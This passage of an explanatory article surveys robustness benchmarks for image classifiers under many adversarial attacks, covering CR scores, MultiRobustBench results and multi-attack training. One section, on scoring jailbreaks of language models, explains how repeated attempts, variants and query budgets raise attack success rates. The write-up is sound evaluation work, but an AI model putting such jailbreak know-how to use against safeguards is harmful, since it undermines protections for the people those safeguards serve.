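- CR-worst = 100 × min over P of [ acc(h, P) / ref(P) ]

Each strength of each attack type counts as a separate P, and so do the unattacked images. The average weights all 181 conditions equally. For the defence in the table above, CR-average over D and E would be 54 and CR-worst would be 25.

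CR-worst is a worst-attack score rather than a union, so it describes one attack used on every image. That attack is the one that leaves the defence furthest behind the dedicated model, which may not be the one that fools the defence most often.

Dai and colleagues criticise mUAR for weighting every attack type equally, which they think leaves it open to bias from differences in difficulty. This is a weak objection, because CR-average also weights its nine types equally, with 20 strengths each. The main difference is that CR-average counts a strong attack of a given type as much as a weak one, so it reveals failures at high strengths that UAR would mostly hide. It is also more exposed to the problem of tiny denominators.

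They also tried combining the results before dividing. For the worst case, this means dividing the defence's lowest accuracy by the lowest dedicated accuracy, even if the two come from different attacks. In our example that gives 10 / 12, or 83, whereas CR-worst gives 25. On the real leaderboard, this version also gave higher scores than CR-worst. The top three models were the same but in the opposite order, so differences between the leading worst-case scores depend partly on the formula.

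### Choosing the dedicated model

In theory, ref(P) is the best accuracy any model of the same general class could reach under P, and CR could never exceed 100. Nobody knows this best accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it with their three ResNet-18s, which are small and quick to train.

A larger network, or one trained on more data, can beat this estimate. If the small dedicated networks reach 50% under some attack and a large defended network reaches 60%, the large network's ratio for that attack is 120. Dai and colleagues accept this because it lets the score reflect improvements from better network design. However, CR compares a defence with a fixed reference point, not with the best achievable result, so a defence with a CR of 100 might still have a lot of room to improve.

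Changing the reference point changes every score. If better training raised the dedicated accuracy against attack E from 12% to 24%, the ratio of 83 would fall to 42, though the defence would be as robust as before. The ratio also doesn't show whether the dedicated model does badly because the attack destroys the information in the picture or because nobody has yet found a good way to train against it.

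Kang and colleagues therefore ask everyone to use the same published ATA values, which come from a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, whatever the design of the defence. This also saves work, since a new defence needs six tests per attack and no extra training. UAR and CR scores on CIFAR-10 still can't be compared directly with each other, because the dedicated networks differ.

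A smaller problem is that, for each dedicated network, Dai and colleagues keep the version from the training stage with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. This probably makes ref(P) slightly too high and the defences' ratios slightly too low.

Scionis and colleagues compare each defence with existing ones. Their "defense frontier" is the highest robust accuracy that any model in the test set achieves at each attack strength. The tester can calculate it without training any models. But the frontier rises whenever someone adds a better model, and if every existing defence is weak against an attack, a weak defence will look good.

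### The stability constant

The stability constant is meant to measure how sharply accuracy falls just outside the attacks a defender prepared for, which CR doesn't describe. In their slides, Dai and colleagues describe the constant as how much the model's accuracy fluctuates under a slightly harder attack.

As a scale of difficulty that works across attack types, Dai and colleagues use the dedicated model's error rate, s(P). If the dedicated model errs on 40% of images under one attack and 42% under another, the second is 2 points harder. The constant is

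L = max of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is any attack the defender trained on, including its weaker versions and no attack at all, and P₂ is any other attack in the suite whose difficulty is within 3 points of P₁'s. Suppose a defence has 55% accuracy under the 40-point attack, which it trained on, and 35% under the 42-point attack. This pair gives 20 / 2, or 10. The constant is the highest value over all such pairs, and lower is better.

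P₂ can be a different type of attack, so a model trained on ℓ2 noise may have a high constant because it fails under a bending attack that is no harder than the noise on this scale.

The constant divides by a difference in difficulty that can be very small, so two attacks of almost equal difficulty can produce a huge value. For example, a 20-point loss of accuracy across a 0.01-point difference in difficulty gives 2,000. The constants that Dai and colleagues report run from below 2 to above 5,000. Widening or narrowing the 3-point window changed the constant for only one of the 16 models, which suggests that pairs of attacks with almost equal difficulty determine its value. Small random errors in the dedicated models' results probably have a large effect on the constant.

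A bad model can also have a good constant. The program that always answers "cat" has a constant of zero, because its accuracy never changes. The constant depends on which attacks a model was trained on, so Dai and colleagues only compare models trained on the same attacks.

### Scores for language models

Language models need slightly different scores because they can give different answers to the same input, so an attacker who fails once can send the same message again. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sets out the main versions of the attack success rate. Let I be 1 if an attempt gets the forbidden answer and 0 otherwise. The tester makes N attempts (n = 1 to N) at each harmful request d in a list, and may have several variants v of the attack, such as different wordings.

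- Average ASR = mean over d and n of I(d, n)
- ASR in any of N attempts = mean over d of [ max over n of I(d, n) ]
- ASR by any variant = mean over d of [ max over v of I(d, v) ]

For example, a tester makes three attempts at each of four requests. One request succeeds every time, another succeeds once, and the other two never do. The average ASR is 4 out of 12 attempts, or 33%. If a request counts as a success when any of its three attempts succeeds, the ASR is 2 out of 4 requests, or 50%.

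ASR by any variant corresponds to union robustness, but it counts the attacker's successes. If it is 80%, every variant failed on the other 20% of requests. ASR in any of N attempts has no close equivalent on the image leaderboards described earlier, because their rules require a model to give the same output each time.

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the figure usually counts goals instead, and that a tester can raise it just by making more attempts per goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

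1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one against the same model. Their method drew 392 answers to each request and in effect succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older method got only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

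The average ASR also doesn't determine the ASR over many attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the rest, while another complies with each request a fifth of the time. Both have an average ASR of 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random.

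To put attacks on an equal footing, Luo and Han fix the number of queries and combine the two "any" scores:

ASR within a query budget = mean over d of [ max over n and v of I(d, n, v) ]

With a budget of 36 queries per request, an attack with one variant gets 36 attempts, while an attack with four variants gets nine attempts per variant. The budget is the same for every attack in a category but ranges from 5 to 80 across categories, so scores are comparable only within a category.

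Luo and Han also use a kind of normalisation when they score a defence. They take the percentage by which it reduces each attack's ASR, compared with the undefended model, and average this over the attacks:

mean reduction = mean over attacks of [ (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before ]

This score compares each defence with a model that has no added defence, whereas the image benchmarks compare it with a model trained for the attack. The score averages the relative reductions in attack success rate (ASR), so cutting an ASR from 90% to 45% counts the same as cutting one from 10% to 5%, though the first leaves nine times as many successful attacks. Averaging can also hide a complete failure. A defence that stops four attacks entirely and does nothing against a fifth has a mean reduction of 80%, and an attacker who knows this will use the fifth.

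## What did the largest image benchmark find, and what does “worse than random guessing” mean?

For MultiRobustBench, the largest multi-attack evaluation of its time, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models under 180 attacks. The best CR-average was 67.76, which means that across the suite the leading model was about two thirds as accurate as small networks trained for each attack. The best CR-worst was 3.30, a result Dai and colleagues summarize in their abstract as "all existing models perform worse than random guessing".

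### The 16 models and their scores

All 16 defences change how a network learns. Six use ordinary adversarial training against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes. Two of these six are larger networks by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose method led RobustBench at the time. Another five train against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. One, called perceptual adversarial training, is by Laidlaw and colleagues and trains against LPIPS attacks.

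Three more add variation regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different outputs to two attacked versions of the same picture. The last model, by Jin and Rinard, uses manifold regularisation, which trains the network on randomly disturbed pictures instead of attacked ones and rewards it for reacting to them as it does to the originals.

These are the top three on each list. The learned noise generator is a method by Madaan and colleagues.

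| List and place | Defence | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-average, 1st | Learned noise generator, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, with extra pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| CR-average, 2nd | Training on ℓ2 changes, with a million synthetic pictures (Rebuffi and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| CR-average, 3rd | Learned noise generator, without extra pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.45 | 63.54 |
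| CR-worst, 1st | Variation regularisation, trained on LPIPS changes | ResNet-50 | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| CR-worst, 2nd | Perceptual adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| CR-worst, 3rd | Manifold regularisation | ResNet-18 | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The three models with the best worst-case scores came fourth, fifth and sixth on the average, and they had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16. The first uses an earlier method by three of the benchmark's authors, and it scored only 3.30. The third beat 13 of the other 15 models in the worst case, although it was the only one not trained on attacked images.

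Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to withstand. Averaged over the 20 strengths of the elastic attack, the best model was 38.48% as accurate as the dedicated networks. This was Rebuffi and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network, which ranked seventh for CR-average. For StAdv, the other attack of this kind, the best result was 50.35%, from perceptual adversarial training, which ranked sixth.

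The two worst-case leaders also have the highest stability constants on the leaderboard, 4,947 and 5,823, so their accuracy can differ sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. Manifold regularisation has the lowest, 1.75, but the comparison is unfair because its designers used no attacks in training, so the formula compares unattacked pictures only with the few attacks that are almost as easy.

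Among models trained on the same attacks, variation regularisation lowered the constant from 2,309.5 to 1,801 for ℓ∞ training and from 1,110 to about 905 for ℓ2 training.

### Longer training, more data and bigger networks

The leaderboard entries differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences help. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their own networks, changing one thing at a time. They repeated the experiments with LPIPS training, ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training and a random mixture of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. To save computing time, they tested these networks with weaker ℓp attacks than the leaderboard uses, and they warn that the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

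In the first experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy of the model every five epochs. With LPIPS training, CR-average generally rose during training, while CR-worst fell. A breakdown by attack type showed that elastic attacks caused the fall. For most other attack types, the worst ratio was highest at or near the end of training, although resistance to LPIPS attacks declined after about 100 epochs.

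With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training, CR-worst dropped quickly in the first 50 epochs and then stayed roughly level. With the mixture, most of the drop came in the first ten epochs. Dai and colleagues explain the drop by noting that an untrained network is in effect guessing, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. As it learns, its answers come to depend on the picture, and an attacker can then change them by changing the picture.

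Because elastic attacks were the problem, Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks of strength 0.7 to the LPIPS training and used whichever of the two attacks gave the larger loss. The curves hardly changed, and the researchers do not explain why. The LPIPS attack may usually have given the larger loss, in which case the network would have learned little from the elastic pictures. The experiment shows only that this way of adding the attack doesn't work, so other ways might.

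The second experiment added a million synthetic pictures from a generative model, so that each training batch had 150 real pictures and 350 synthetic ones. An LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 then reached a CR-average of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues describe as better than anything on the leaderboard. But this is only 1.38 points above the leader's 67.76, and it comes from the weaker tests, so the lead may not be real. The gain over the same network without extra data is more reliable, because both were measured with the same tests.

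The extra pictures helped much less in the worst case. CR-worst stayed about the same with LPIPS or ℓ∞ training, fell with ℓ2 training and rose with the mixture. For the LPIPS-trained network, the worst ratios improved for LPIPS, all three ℓp types and both JPEG attacks. They did not improve for elastic attacks and clearly got worse for StAdv and ReColor. The million extra pictures helped mainly against the kinds of change that the network already handled fairly well.

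The third experiment compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. The two smaller networks generally had higher CR scores, which is surprising because earlier work had found that larger networks do better against the ℓp attacks they train on. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks fit too closely to the attacks used in training. However, the larger LPIPS-trained networks tended to have higher worst ratios for StAdv and ReColor.

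Clean accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with network size either. With ℓ∞ training, the 101-layer network was well ahead, which fits the statement in Dai and colleagues' slides that smaller models generally have lower clean accuracy. With LPIPS training, however, the smaller networks were more accurate on clean pictures as well. These results don't show that defenders should use small networks, because they come from one family of networks, and most of the leading entries on the leaderboard are larger than a ResNet-18.

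### Entries since 2023

In December 2025 the MultiRobustBench website still had the same nine attack types at 20 strengths and two rankings, both for CIFAR-10. The leaderboard has added at least one defence since the paper: E-AT, which briefly retrains an already defended network and concentrates on the attacks it handles worst. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) quote E-AT's CR-average from the leaderboard as 52.17, which is well below the top score.

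Wang and colleagues also ran the benchmark on their own method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, which retrains a defended network on 21 types of attack, one at a time. It chooses the next attack by estimating how much each one helps or harms robustness to the others. Its best CR-average across four network designs was 61.87. On the same design as the 2023 leader, it scored 61.05 with about a twelfth of the computation, while the learned noise generator scored 63.54 without extra data.

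This result is modest because the 21 attacks include elastic, JPEG and perceptual attacks that MultiRobustBench also tests. The 2023 models were trained on far fewer of the benchmark's attack types.

Wang and colleagues do not report a CR-worst. Other recent papers measure progress on narrower sets of attacks. For instance, *S2O* reports gains in union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, a measure that excludes bending.

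Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that defences against unforeseen attacks still do not reach high robustness across attacks, citing the 2023 benchmark. *Auto-ART* lists worst-case robustness to many attacks first among five open problems, also based on the 2023 result.

The finding therefore probably still holds, but these later papers repeat it without retesting it. Testing the strongest current networks could give different numbers.

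### From a ratio of 3.30 to "worse than guessing"

CR-worst is a ratio, so it takes one more step to compare it with guessing. Let P* be the attack that gave the top model its lowest ratio. By the definition of CR-worst,

acc(h, P*) = 0.033 × ref(P*) ≤ 3.3%

because the dedicated accuracy, ref(P*), cannot exceed 100%. The model's lowest accuracy over the whole suite must be this low or lower. If the dedicated networks were right 60% of the time under P*, for example, the model's accuracy was about 2%.

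CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. A program that picks a class at random for each picture will be right 10% of the time, or about 1,000 times on the 10,000 test pictures. The top model gets at most 330 right under its worst attack. The other 15 models score lower, so they also do worse than random guessing.

The claim is that for each model, at least one attack in the suite lowers accuracy to below 10%, though not necessarily the same attack for every model. The claim does not describe ordinary use, where the model with the highest worst-case accuracy is right 72.47% of the time.

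A trained network can do worse than chance because its answer depends on the picture, and the attacker looks for alterations that turn a right answer into a wrong one. A random guess doesn't depend on the picture, so altering the picture can't make it less accurate. Undefended networks routinely fall to 0% accuracy under small ℓ∞ changes, and scores below chance are normal for a network that can't withstand an attack. The 2023 result is discouraging because all 16 models were built for robustness, several of them with many attacks in mind.

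### A classifier that ignores the picture

The same definitions have an awkward consequence for the score. The result below is derived from the formula and is not one of the benchmark's measurements.

The program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time, with or without an attack. Its lowest ratio is the one with the largest denominator:

CR-worst = 100 × 10% / (highest dedicated accuracy) ≥ 10

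The highest dedicated accuracy is presumably the one on unattacked pictures. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 gets 95.2% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures right. With that figure, the cat program would score about 10.5, more than three times the score of the best real defence.

MultiRobustBench would not accept the program, because its rules require nonzero gradients, even though the program's answers really are immune to every change.

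Excluding it removes only the extreme case. An untrained network does have gradients, and according to Dai and colleagues it keeps about 10% accuracy under the worst attack. In their ℓ∞, ℓ2 and mixed training runs, CR-worst was high at the start and fell as the network learned. Someone using CR-worst alone to decide when to stop training might well stop before the network had learned anything.

The worst-case leaders' low clean accuracy could be a mild form of the same effect, since a network that reacts less to everything in a picture also reacts less to an attacker's changes. Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. Still, the three models have some real robustness. Their clean accuracy is above 70%, so their outputs depend heavily on the picture, and one of them has the best record against StAdv.

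CR-average gives the cat program a more sensible score. If the dedicated networks were 50% accurate under every attack, the program would score 20. For it to match the leader's 67.76, the harmonic mean of the dedicated accuracies would have to be below 15%, so even networks trained for each attack would be doing little better than guessing on most of the suite. The program's low accuracy on clean images would also make its failure obvious.

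Readers therefore need the other two figures to interpret a CR-worst score. They also need to compare the score with about 10 rather than zero, because random guessing scores about 10 on CIFAR-10. Below that level, the ranking mostly compares defences that failed. I would not choose a defence based on the gap between first and third place, 3.30 against 2.47, which amounts to at most 83 pictures in 10,000 if both models have the same worst attack.

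### Are the attacks too strong?

The strongest ℓp attacks in MultiRobustBench are about three to five times as strong as the ones the defenders trained with, so a designer could fairly reply that they never promised protection against attacks that strong. People can see an ℓ∞ change of 0.1, which can shift every colour value in an image by 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, although Dai and colleagues call the attacks imperceptible.

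Dividing by the dedicated accuracy partly corrects for this. The ℓp attacks also don't seem to be the main problem, since Dai and colleagues report that spatial attacks generally dominate the worst-case scores. The two perceptually trained leaders scored only 3.30 and 3.04, even though they had trained on LPIPS changes twice as large as the largest in the test.

However, StAdv and ReColor also have wide ranges, both going up to 0.1. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use ordinary strengths of 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor, following the papers that introduced these attacks. A reader cannot tell from a single CR-worst figure whether a model failed at an ordinary strength or only at the top of the range. The MultiRobustBench website has graphs of accuracy against strength for each attack type, which are more useful to someone who expects only small changes.

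Testing a wide range of attack sizes can reveal weaknesses that small attacks miss. In the original 2019 ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 changes. It seemed to resist weak elastic attacks well, but its accuracy collapsed at larger sizes. Testing only weak attacks would have suggested that ℓ2 training protects against bending.

The chosen range of attack strengths can also rule out a below-chance result in advance. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strengths of their non-ℓp attacks until a defended CIFAR-10 network kept between 20% and 60% accuracy under most of them. That network averaged 35.88% accuracy against these attacks, and 50.67% after retraining with their method. Both averages are far above random guessing, as was likely given how the strengths were set.

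The objection narrows the 2023 claim but does not refute it. The models fall below chance somewhere within the tested ranges, but CR-worst alone does not show that they do so at the strengths their designers had in mind.

### How much depends on elastic attacks?

Elastic attacks account for the fall in CR-worst during long LPIPS training, and they are also the main reason extra data did not change the worst-case result. A critic could say that a benchmark of 180 attacks ends up measuring one type.

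This is partly how a worst-case score should work. An attacker who finds that bending the picture succeeds has no reason to try anything else, and a defence that handles the other eight types will not stop them. But this assumes the bent picture still shows the same thing. MultiRobustBench uses a definition from Kang and colleagues in which ε limits how far each pixel shifts before a smoothing step averages neighbouring shifts. At the top strength of 1, no pixel should therefore move more than about one pixel's width along either axis. People could probably still recognise most such pictures, but Dai and colleagues, who print examples at every strength, report no test with human raters.

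The published figures don't show whether the headline result would hold without elastic attacks. The scores might stay low, because StAdv is also hard for these models. Visitors to the website can check this by choosing which attack types count towards the scores.

The training results depend more heavily on elastic attacks. A team with good reason to rule them out would be misled by the finding that longer training harms the worst case, because in the LPIPS experiment longer training improved the worst ratio for most other attack types. That team would also have reason to be more cautious about synthetic data, which made the LPIPS-trained network worse against recolouring.

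### Is a small network the wrong yardstick?

The dedicated networks are ResNet-18s. A larger network might reach a higher accuracy under the same attack, which would lower every CR score. The models would still do worse than random guessing, because that conclusion relies only on the dedicated accuracy being at most 100%. Weaker dedicated networks would raise the scores, but the models would still classify the same few pictures correctly.

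The yardstick matters more when a low score is used to judge how much improvement is possible. A ratio of 3.3 means that the dedicated networks were about 30 times as accurate as the defence under that attack. Whether this shows that a much better defence exists depends on the actual accuracies. Accuracies of 60% and 2% would leave a lot of room for improvement, but if they were 12% and 0.4%, the dedicated networks would be barely more accurate than the cat program.

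The second case is realistic, since the best dedicated network did no better than guessing under the strongest JPEG attack in the original ImageNet-UA tests. A low ratio then mainly separates networks that give nearly the same answer for every image from networks that don't, and dividing by the dedicated accuracy no longer usefully corrects for difficulty. The MultiRobustBench website can plot a defence's accuracy against the dedicated accuracy for each attack type, so readers can check which case applies.

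### Small pictures and ten classes

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and high, so a one-pixel shift is a larger fraction of the picture's width than it would be in a normal photograph. The pictures also lack fine detail that might help a network. For both reasons, the result may not carry over to large photographs in the same form.

Some newer results hint that larger pictures are not always harder to defend. The defence in *Robust CurveMoE* has a union accuracy of 39.65% over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet-100, compared with 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes but much smaller pictures. However, the datasets differ in more than picture size, equal attack bounds do not mean the same thing at different resolutions, and none of the three attacks warps the picture, so this is weak evidence about the attacks that caused the most trouble in MultiRobustBench.

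Whether a model does worse than random guessing depends partly on the number of classes. Chance is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 in ImageNet-UA kept 0.7% accuracy under the Kaleidoscope attack, so it did better than random guessing but was still wrong more than 99 times in 100. A CIFAR-10 model with 3% accuracy would be below chance, but neither model would be of any use against the attack in question, so the accuracy itself is a better guide than whether it is above or below chance.

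### An attacker with full access

The attacks in MultiRobustBench use the model's gradients, which requires a complete copy of the model. This is realistic for many of the 16 entries, because anyone can download them. Someone attacking a company's private classifier would usually see only its answers. They would have to find a harmful change through many queries, or prepare one on a similar model and hope it also worked on the private one. Both are harder, so accuracy under such an attack could be well above 3.3%.

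Other features of the test make the models look better than they are. Most of the attacks outside the ℓp group search for only 20 or 40 steps, and a longer or better-designed search might find harmful changes that these miss. Each attack also works alone, but a real attacker could both bend and recolour a picture. The 3.3% is therefore an upper bound on the top model's accuracy against an attacker with a full copy of the model and a free choice of method. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound for an attacker without a copy, so an operator who relies on keeping the model private needs a separate test of how much protection that gives.

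## Why does protection against one attack fail to carry over to others?

Adversarial training makes a network rely on features that the training attack cannot change much. If a different attack can change those features, the training gives little protection against it.

Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case in a network trained on ℓ∞ changes to MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Most pixels are background, with a value of 0, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 cannot raise any of them above 0.3. The network's first layer had learned filters that respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3, so the attacker's noise had little effect on the later layers. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change on a few pixels and push them past this threshold. The network kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 12.1% under ℓ1 and 11.3% under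 ℓ2 attacks.

The filters also hide the weakness from gradient attacks, an effect called gradient masking. Below the threshold, a background pixel has almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient does not indicate which pixels to raise. Under the ℓ2 bound, the network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's answers.

Larger pictures show a similar weakness. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to the ℓ∞-trained RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* profiled.

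### A task where no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for one simple task, the conflict is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁, …, x_d are independent normal variables with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

The feature x₀ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the other features is almost useless alone, but the sum of many of them is a good clue.

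Suppose d is 10,000, α is 2 and p₀ is 95%, so that η is 0.02. One classifier could use only the sign of x₀, and another only the sign of the sum of the weak features. The model's formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.04 | ℓ1 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 is too small to flip x₀ from 1 to −1, but applied to all 10,000 weak features it shifts their sum by 400, moving the mean from 200 to −200. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip x₀, but it shifts the sum by at most 2.

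The theorem extends this to every classifier, including those that combine all the features. With an ℓ∞ limit of 2η and an ℓ1 limit of 2, the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error of a program that always answers "+1".

The proof needs only one attack of each kind. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, which gives them exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which does the same to the strong feature.

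After the ℓ∞ attack, an example labelled +1 has a strong feature from the +1 distribution and weak features from the −1 distribution. An example labelled −1 has the same combination after the ℓ1 attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

To turn this into a bound, let a be the probability that the classifier answers "+1" for this combination, and b the probability that it answers "+1" for the reverse one. Then

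accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½a + ½(1 − b)

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½b + ½(1 − a)

These add up to 1, so their average is 50%. A cleverer attacker can only lower it, and union accuracy can't exceed the average.

The theorem holds for classifiers of any size, trained by any method, so more data or computing power would not help. But it applies only when the features are independent once the label is known, and each attacker has just enough allowance to flip one group of features.

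Other limits give a different result. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an ℓ∞ limit of 1.5η and an ℓ1 limit of 3, with α = 2, p₀ of about 97.7% and at least 200 weak features. The following classifier then has a union accuracy of at least 65%:

f(x) = sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d) )

The formula uses only the sign of x₀, so an ℓ1 attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ further once its sign has changed. The rest of the attacker's allowance has little effect on the sum.

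This protection fails if the attacker can mix the two methods. With two thirds of the ℓ∞ allowance and one third of the ℓ1 allowance, they can set x₀ to zero and remove the average signal from every weak feature. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. Against a non-linear classifier like this one, mixing two ℓp attacks can reduce accuracy more than either attack alone.

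A second theorem covers small rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those positions, but then it relies entirely on weak features that ℓ∞ noise can flip. Any classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels (N = 49), Tramèr and Boneh show that one classifier can keep its error below 10% against ℓ∞ noise and another can do the same against shifts, but any single classifier must average at least about 42.5% across both.

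### MNIST and CIFAR-10 results

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on one attack or several and tested each on 1,000 pictures. For training on several attacks, they generated an attacked version of each picture with every method. The "average" strategy minimises the mean loss over these versions:

min over θ of the average, across the data, of [ mean over k of ( max over δ in S_k of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

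Here S_k is the set of changes that attack k allows. The "maximum" strategy replaces the mean over k with a maximum, so the network trains only on the most damaging version of each picture. The mean corresponds to average robustness and the maximum to union robustness.

These are the MNIST accuracies, in per cent, with limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
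|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, maximum | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If one network could match each single-attack network's accuracy against its own attack, and it classified the same pictures correctly under every attack, its union accuracy would be 71.8%. The best result was 52.4%. Part of this gap is due to gradient masking. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned threshold filters, which made their training attacks miss many of the harmful ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes.

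On CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1, the gap was smaller.

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, maximum | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Without any trade-off, the union accuracy could have reached 66.2%, about five points above the best result. The network trained against ℓ1 attacks also kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so a network can have substantial protection against both on real pictures at these attack strengths.

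A network trained against two kinds of attack can still be more vulnerable when an attacker combines them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations with shifts had a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for one trained on ℓ∞ noise alone. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could use part of the noise allowance and part of the rotation and shift allowance on the same image.

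### Better ways to train on several ℓp attacks

The average and maximum strategies run each attack separately. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that this misses harmful changes, because a search under one bound never uses directions that the other bounds allow. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the searches. At every step it does the following:

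1. From the current altered picture, take one step in the way that each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks would.
2. Pull each of the three results back inside its own bound.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss and continue from there.

The network then trains on the final picture. Training this way gave a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for the maximum strategy and 34.9% for the average. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the average strategy and 34.9% for the maximum.

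The older strategies therefore ranked in opposite order on the two datasets, although only the maximum strategy directly targets the union. They were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the training settings that Maini and colleagues tried for the maximum strategy gave more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%. Their union accuracy for the maximum strategy was 42.1%, about ten points below the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh reported at the same attack strengths, so implementation and testing details matter a great deal.

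All of these methods run several searches for every picture. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) reduces the computation by choosing one attack at random for each training batch. It also adds a penalty when the network gives different class probabilities for the original picture, an attacked version and a noisy version.

A second network generates the noise. The classifier takes a trial training step on noisy pictures, and the researchers adjust the generator so that, after this step, the classifier has a lower loss under the chosen attack. The noise is therefore meant to help with training and doesn't need to fool the classifier.

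Their CIFAR-10 comparison uses the same WideResNet-28-10 network for each of the main methods. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 2000/255 for ℓ1 and 128/255 for ℓ2, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 44.9 | 26.2 | 55.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 86.0 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| Maximum | 84.2 | 39.9 | 57.9 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 16.3 |
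| MSD | 82.7 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 63.1 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| Random attack with learned noise | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

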